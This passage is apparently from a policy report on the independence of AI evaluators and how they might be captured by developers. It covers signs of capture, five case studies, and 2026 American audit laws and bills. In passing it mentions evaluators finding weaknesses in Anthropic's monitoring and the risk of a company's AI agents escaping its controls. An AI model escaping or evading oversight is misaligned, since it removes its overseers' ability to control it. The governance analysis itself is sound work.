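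Access to a third party with power matters because most advisors have little power themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI models, published an open letter on this in September 2026. The Forum's demands in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include "prompt and unfiltered communication" with developers' boards. A regulator or legislature would be a stronger audience, because directors may share the company's interest in keeping a problem quiet. To measure access, one could read the advisor's contract to see whom the advisor may contact without permission, then count how often it has done so and check what happened next.

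Access alone can be a misleading sign of accountability, because the third party may do nothing. The Belfer Center study also checked 211 adverse findings for signs that policymakers had used them. It found such signs for 40, and only one case involved binding action.

### Whether the advisor's work has changed

Back-checks by a second evaluator are the best test of whether a monitor reports accurately. Researchers would track how well the two sets of results agreed as the monitor's relationship with the developer went on.

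The direction of any disagreement matters as well as its size. Honest errors should favour the developer about half the time. Suppose the two evaluators disagree on ten tests, and the first evaluator's result is more favourable to the developer in nine of them. If the first evaluator's errors were random, they would favour the developer in at least nine of the ten tests only about 1% of the time. If the gap also grew each year, capture would be a more likely explanation than a method that was too lenient from the start.

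A back-check, in which a second evaluator repeats the first one's tests, can show whether a log is empty because the models are safe or because the first evaluator missed something. But it will miss a fault if both evaluators rely on the same flawed tools or the same data from the developer. It can also produce a false alarm if the developer updates the model between the two tests.

Without back-checks, researchers could compare an evaluator's work on developers that cooperate with it with its work on those that do not. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's evaluations as a partnership or as having no company involvement. METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' involvement in June 2025, while its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 that year were partnerships. But the companies and models also differ, so a gentler report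 on a partner would not show that the partnership made it gentler.

Reduced scope after criticism is a subtler warning sign than dismissal. A developer that dislikes a report can keep the evaluator but offer less time, fewer models or a narrower question for the next review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that restrictive terms could stop evaluators from following up unexpected findings, and that a developer's control over evaluators' notes could weaken their independence.

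Researchers could check whether a developer narrows an evaluator's scope after a critical report by comparing the agreements before and after it, including the systems covered, the staff available for interview and the number of days allowed. Both agreements would have to be public. A narrower scope may also have an innocent explanation, such as a security breach or a question that the evaluator has already answered. A developer has no reason to narrow the scope for an evaluator that never criticises it, so an unchanged scope is reassuring only if the evaluator had already criticised the developer. METR's access to Anthropic grew in the months after its critical May review, which is a good sign, although Anthropic was also under public pressure by then.

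### Who has power over the advisor

Control over publication, money and jobs indicates how exposed an advisor is to capture. It does not show that the advisor has given in.

A developer that controls publication can keep a finding from the public without changing the evaluator's mind. Researchers can ask how many passages the developer removed, what reasons it gave, whether the cuts affected the conclusions and who settles disputes. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only within a time limit and only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy.

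But a report may have few redactions because the evaluator itself left out the awkward material to protect its access to future models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes this risk.

Another sign is who chooses the advisor, pays them and decides whether to keep them on. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing and who pays. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite research on early audits that companies called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results.

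The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and says that safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen shows that this is an exaggeration, but the claim is much closer to the truth for unreleased models.

One could measure this kind of dependence by recording the share of an advisor's income that comes from the developer, including free computing, and how long the advisor's position is guaranteed. An advisor that takes nothing from the developer may still have indirect ties. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators.

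Financial ties don't necessarily make an evaluator lenient. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and the next year Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. If Anthropic still owns its stake, a Goodfire investor could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

Staff movement matters because a future job can be one of the hidden favours Tirole described. Researchers could count how many people on an evaluation recently worked for the developer, joined it afterwards or were discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

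AEF-1, a checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, is much narrower on this point. It includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects in a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), that this misses people who have just left a company, finished consulting for it or hope to join it. For example, one evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist would not have learned about the talks.

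Counting staff moves can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. Someone who left a developer in protest may be its toughest critic, and former employees know where to look for problems. Few people have the skills to test advanced models, so some will move between evaluators and developers even if nobody is captured. It would be more worrying if people who later joined a developer had written milder reports about it than their colleagues did.

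### Signs that prove little

A sign is useful only if captured and independent advisors differ in how often they show it. Frequent meetings fail this test because an evaluator may be becoming friends with a developer's staff, or may need to talk to them to find out the truth.

The prominence of an advisory body's members is also weak evidence. Well-known people often have other income and a reputation to protect, so they may find it easier to resign. But they may be too busy to study the details, and a company may want their names more than their advice. DeepMind's panel of prominent reviewers wrote two critical reports, and the company still closed the panel.

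Praise from an advisor is uninformative because it is easy to give, and both a satisfied advisor and a captured one would give it. Even Meta's Oversight Board, which often criticises the company, praised it in May 2026. Harsh criticism can be equally uninformative if it concerns something the developer does not mind changing.

### What a resignation reveals

When board members resign in protest, that is good evidence against capture, because it shows that at least some of them were still independent. It is also evidence that accountability has failed, since the company did not feel bound by their advice.

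The clearest example is Axon's board, where eight members voted against a trial of the Taser drone and nine later resigned. Unless the membership had changed in between, at least one person who had supported the trial also left. This suggests some members were protesting Axon's broken promise to consult them, not just the weapon.

A resignation is stronger evidence when the advisor gives up more by leaving. A professor who leaves an unpaid council may lose only a few meetings, while an evaluator that stops working with a developer may lose access it cannot get elsewhere. The reason for resigning also matters. When the members of NASA's safety panel resigned, for example, they did not do so in protest.

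Resignations can also make a board more lenient, even if nobody changes their mind, because the strongest critics are usually the first to go and the company may be able to choose their replacements. A lack of resignations proves little, since members may be content or may think they can do more good by staying.

### Five cases

The table applies the eight signs to five relationships. "Unknown" means that the public record does not provide an answer.

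| Sign | Axon's board | OpenAI's council | METR at Anthropic | VIGOR's committee | Gujarat auditors, old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What followed unwelcome advice | Axon announced a drone anyway, then paused it after resignations | OpenAI planned to go ahead, then shelved adult mode after a leak | METR expected changes to a report; effect on safeguards unknown | Merck did a narrower analysis than the committee wanted | Auditors rarely gave any |
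| Published reasons for rejecting advice | Smith defended the drone in public | Unknown | Anthropic explained its redactions; otherwise unknown | None at the time | Unknown |
| Who controls publication | The board, except on secret products | OpenAI | METR, but Anthropic can redact | Merck | Auditors reported to the plant and the regulator |
| Who selects, pays and renews | Axon at first, later largely the board; Axon paid | OpenAI selects; pay unknown | Anthropic invites METR; donors fund it | Probably Merck | The plant |
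| Agreement with back-checks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No direct check, but a later trial confirmed the danger | Very poor |
| Staff movement | Unknown | Unknown | One evaluator discussed a job at Anthropic | The chair signed a contract to advise Merck | Unknown |
| Scope after criticism | Axon bypassed the board on school drones | Unknown | Access grew | Merck's cutoff date excluded three heart attacks | Unknown |
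| Access to a third party with power | None by right | None by right | METR could not share its evidence with Parliament | The FDA could request records after the trial | A regulator that could close plants |

No single sign is enough to tell accountability from capture. Most members of Axon's advisory board opposed the company that paid them, while auditors in Gujarat filed many false reports even though their regulator could close plants.

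Back-checks exposed the false reports in Gujarat, but neither AI case has them. A council's opinions can't be measured again as smoke can, but someone could give the same confidential briefing to a second panel that the developer did not choose and compare the two panels' advice. A second evaluator checking METR's work would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Adding up the good and bad entries in each column would be a mistake, because some signs overlap and some matter much more than others. For example, a company that selects an advisor often also controls what the advisor can publish. The eight signs are a synthesis of evidence from several fields, and nobody has validated them as a scale.

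### Published measures of independence

No validated measure of capture for AI evaluators seems to exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues list independent outside assessment without capture among the field's open problems. The existing tools mostly describe the conditions under which evaluators work. AEF-1 covers a single evaluation, while *FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluators on a spectrum from in-house to contracted to independent. METR is hard to place on that spectrum because it takes no payment from Anthropic but works there under terms that Anthropic has to accept.

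The most detailed scheme is by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and rated the independence of the ten that ran tests, where the African participants had helped to design or analyse them. The scheme has four levels:

- none, when evaluators have no documented control over what they test, how they test it or what they publish;
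- minimal, when they contribute material but cannot run or continue the evaluation;
- partial, when they control the design and publication but depend on resources that someone else can withdraw;
- high, when they control the design, testing and publication, and only a lack of resources limits them.

Only two projects reached the highest level. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data or access to models were never rated above partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions. Three researchers rated every case separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed, but they did not report how often they initially disagreed.

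The scheme treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free credits from a technology company as only partly so. METR's donations would therefore rate higher than its free tokens. METR's work inside Anthropic would probably rate as partly under its control at best, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Adan and colleagues have not yet studied evaluators in high-income countries, but plan to.

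They also refuse to give numerical scores, which they think would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Their caution is reasonable, but it makes it harder to test whether the ratings predict anything. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that nobody can measure independence in absolute terms, and that what matters is whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a similar test. Public trust matters, but it doesn't establish independence, because people can trust a captured evaluator or suspect an honest one.

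To validate a scale of capture, researchers would have to rate many relationships before anyone knew how accurate the monitors were, then compare the ratings with back-checks or with faults found later. AI has too few long relationships for that at present, but factory and financial auditing have thousands, so researchers could test the signs there first.

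## Do new laws and proposed rules loosen developers' hold on their evaluators?

An AI developer can control an evaluator by choosing it, paying it, limiting what it sees, editing what it publishes or ignoring what it finds. New American laws leave most of this control in place, and as of December 2026 their main requirements have not yet taken effect.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer will have to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

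Illinois went further in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits become compulsory only a year later.

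The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the very largest developers to hire a federally licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The bill has sponsors from both parties. The House sent it to committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This creates work for evaluators, but developers still arrange the tests.

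The table compares the American texts with a more ambitious plan from Kalkar and colleagues, who want a compulsory fund to pay evaluators.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Pooled-fund plan (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | A fund administrator |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come | All developers, through compulsory fees |
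| What the evaluator can see | Whatever the developer agrees to | Materials it reasonably needs | Materials, records, staff and systems | What its test plan requires, with binding arbitration |
| Who controls publication | No rule on findings | The developer, within limits | The developer, but officials can review redactions | Set rules for each audience |
| What follows a bad finding | Nothing by law | Possible fines | A written reply, and an emergency order in extreme cases | Correction and retesting, or action by a regulator or court |

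CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, finds that states have passed modest measures that match what the industry already does, while stricter bills have failed.

### Choosing the evaluator

Illinois will let each developer pick its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models, but no agency will check this beforehand. California's designation should give buyers some assurance about an IVO's skills and conflicts of interest. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors. Neither measure stops a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator over a strict one.

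The FRONTIER Act would narrow developers' choice of evaluator. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) after finding them independent of the AI industry. The developer would then hire a licensed IVO "of its choice", in the words of the Foundation for American Innovation.

A licence could still make evaluators more honest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it approved models whose risks turned out to be poorly controlled. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

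Suppose, with invented numbers, that an IVO has five clients and that future work from each is worth 8. If it publishes a damaging finding about one of them, it gains 6 in reputation but loses that client, for a net loss of 2. If it stays silent and the problem is exposed anyway, it loses its licence and all five clients, worth 40 in total. Publishing is better if the chance of exposure is above 5%, because 5% of 40 is 2.

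But the other four developers may also drop an IVO that has criticised one of their competitors. The IVO would then lose 34 by publishing, and staying silent would be the worse choice only if the chance of exposure were above 85%. A licence is therefore a much weaker safeguard when all the developers can avoid strict evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the financial crisis. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. The government's designation of these agencies did not prevent this.

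In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI policy group Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill behind California's law.

Competition could attract new firms and better methods, which a young field needs. But firms compete to please whoever hires them, and a developer may value leniency more than accuracy. The FRONTIER Act would also make IVOs harder to hold accountable in court. If a licensed IVO had assessed a model that caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

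Under the pooled-fund plan, an administrator would assign the work. IVOs would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement. This resembles the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, except that the administrator could match evaluators to the task, which would also give it more room to favour friends.

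### Paying for the work

Both state laws let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would apply the same rule to a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. These rules prevent the crudest deals, but an evaluator can still hope that a mild report will get it hired again, and that hope probably caused much of the damage in Gujarat.

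Illinois also forbids developers from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, for example, it could not use Goodfire as its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a consultancy that sells a developer other services. That question could soon matter, because Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it was working with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts financial auditors.

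Their fund would charge each developer in advance, based on how much evaluation its models were likely to need. The administrator would pay IVOs for completing agreed stages, such as handing over their evidence, and would not need to see their findings. The idea has precedents. Companies already pay compulsory fees to fund the US body that oversees financial auditors, and drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews.

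Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests, similar to Gujarat's back-checks, that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. Neither state law requires such tests. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it would not make these checks routine.

A fund would need new legislation and several new institutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different framework, questions whether it makes sense to build a private assessment industry for roughly five leading developers. Government staff might do the work faster and more independently. They would not depend on developers for business, though a legislature could cut their budget.

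### Getting to see the evidence

Illinois auditors will have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can restrict them to reading documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The Act does not specifically mention staff interviews or access to working systems, though auditors may learn the most from these.

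The audit's scope is also narrow. Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the Act, including whether it follows the safety framework it wrote. They do not have to judge whether that framework is good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

By contrast, IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The developer would have to give IVOs timely access to staff and systems, and the IVOs would have to report any serious limits on what they could see. But under the bill, protection is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably measure either, so a lenient IVO could defend almost any conclusion.

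The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also leave gaps, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. A developer that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could keep that model outside the rules.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator state in advance what it wants to test and what evidence it needs. The body that designates IVOs would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator could make a binding decision if the developer refused. They borrow parts of this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that they need the data they request and lets companies offer alternatives.

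An evaluator could also find "insufficient evidence", which would discourage secrecy because a developer could no longer withhold data and still pass. Evaluators can already describe gaps in their evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, but a customer or regulator would find a formal failure to pass harder to overlook.

### Publishing the findings

The Illinois auditor will deliver its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

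State officials can also request the report, but the developer can give them a redacted version. They could therefore end up like Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee, which had to question Anthropic without seeing the evidence. The Act also gives the auditor no right to publish its own account or to explain how much the redacted passages matter.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government much more information. IVOs would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and federal officials could see the unredacted text and the evidence behind it. If they or participating state attorneys general thought the public version left out too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The bill does not give the IVO the same right, although the IVO would know best what had been removed.

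Kalkar and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by giving different readers different versions of the evaluator's findings. The developer and the designating body would receive the full version, as would any regulator or court that might need to order a correction. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

This plan could give the public less information than it gets now. Even with redactions, METR's report on Anthropic contained far more than a short statement. Legislators would receive only anonymous, combined findings from many evaluations, so Byrne's committee would still not have seen the evidence about Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends detailed public reports in which the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

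### Ignoring the result

Illinois auditors will list serious breaches and recommend improvements, but the developer will have no legal duty to reply. If a developer breaks its own safety framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, so developers may worry more about a damaging public report.

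The FRONTIER Act sets out a process that comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense:

1. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it will do about the recommendations.
2. The IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion of its reply.

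This section of the bill would require a developer to answer the recommendations but not to follow them, though the Under Secretary could write rules that require corrections in some circumstances. A developer that failed to reply could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The bill's strongest response would apply only to the most extreme cases. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Many faults that ought to delay a release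 would fall below that threshold, and an IVO could not delay a release by itself.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes steps developers could take without a new law. Each developer would make a senior employee responsible for the findings, publish which recommendations it would adopt, and report its progress. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. That could have helped before the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand.

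### How close should evaluators get?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and the pooled-fund plan differ most on how closely evaluators should work with developers. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work. It argues that outsiders cannot otherwise assess dangers such as a company's own AI agents escaping its controls.

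METR's early visits support this argument. In three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring. That summer, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not run tests on the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A permanent team could have arranged access beforehand and would have known the systems better.

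Kalkar and colleagues think embedding can lead to capture because it makes evaluation on a company's terms seem normal and directs attention to the questions the company considers important. They also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators' close ties to developers' staff could create an ideological "monoculture". Some of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI, and those organisations could gain business from the group's proposal to evaluate many more uses of it. But METR's disclosures about its staff's social ties support the group's concern.

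The two proposals could be combined. An independent fund could choose an evaluator and place it inside a developer for several years, much as the NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Evidence from factory audits gives this combination some support, since payment seemed to matter more than repeated visits.

Some of the disagreement would remain, because a fund could only assign evaluators from the same small social world, and a team that stays inside a company will make friends there. Developers can host evaluators now, whereas a compulsory fund might take years to set up. Waiting for better rules would mean learning less about current models, but if evaluators accept poor terms now, those terms could become harder to change once everyone is used to them.

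### Rotation in a small field

Critics of Illinois's law doubt that enough good auditors exist. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group, argued that no credible system of independent AI audits existed yet. A trade group has an interest in delaying regulation, but Kalkar and colleagues also think the pool of qualified evaluators is small. California's designations could help developers in Illinois find a competent auditor, though the criteria may not be ready until the day the first audits become compulsory.

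Rotation is difficult with so few evaluators. Suppose three IVOs take turns at a developer for two years each. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so each IVO would miss about 24 models during its four years away. Requiring team members to leave at different times would preserve more knowledge, but they might still be reluctant to upset their employer's client.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, recommends cooling-off periods, standard terms and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to bargain each evaluator down. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, could be a starting point. It is voluntary, but California's agency must consider existing standards, including those AI auditors have written. Illinois will go beyond AEF-1's question about current employment by requiring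 auditors to list any conflicts of interest among their staff, which should include talks about a job with the developer.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a cooling-off period that stops evaluators from moving to a rival, to protect the developer's secrets. A cooling-off period can also serve the public by stopping evaluators from joining a developer they have just assessed, which removes a reason to be lenient. Developers have more to gain from the first kind, so a contract they draft may leave out the second. Neither state law requires either kind. A long gap would discourage some of the few people who can do this work, which is an argument for limiting it to a year or two and to those who made important judgements.

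### Political control

A government that decides who counts as independent gains its own hold over evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes licences. One ground for revoking a licence would be that technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. That test is broad enough that an administration close to a particular developer could use it against a persistent critic.

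The bill contains some protection against this. Panels of experts would advise on licences, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. But the bill does not require the office to examine whether they were independent of the government that licenses them.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government could designate IVOs, much as the nonprofit ABET accredits American engineering degrees. This would partly insulate the process from elections, but AI companies might gain influence over that body instead. Companies can easily become involved. California's agency, for example, must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the technology, but they will also help write the standards for the people who check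 their employers.

Federal law could also prevent states from correcting a bad licensing system. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risks, and they name Illinois's law as a target. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while giving Washington the power to block unsafe models. National rules would spare developers duplicate audits. But if the Under Secretary licensed only lenient evaluators, a state could only enforce the federal rules and could not require a developer to hire a stricter evaluator.
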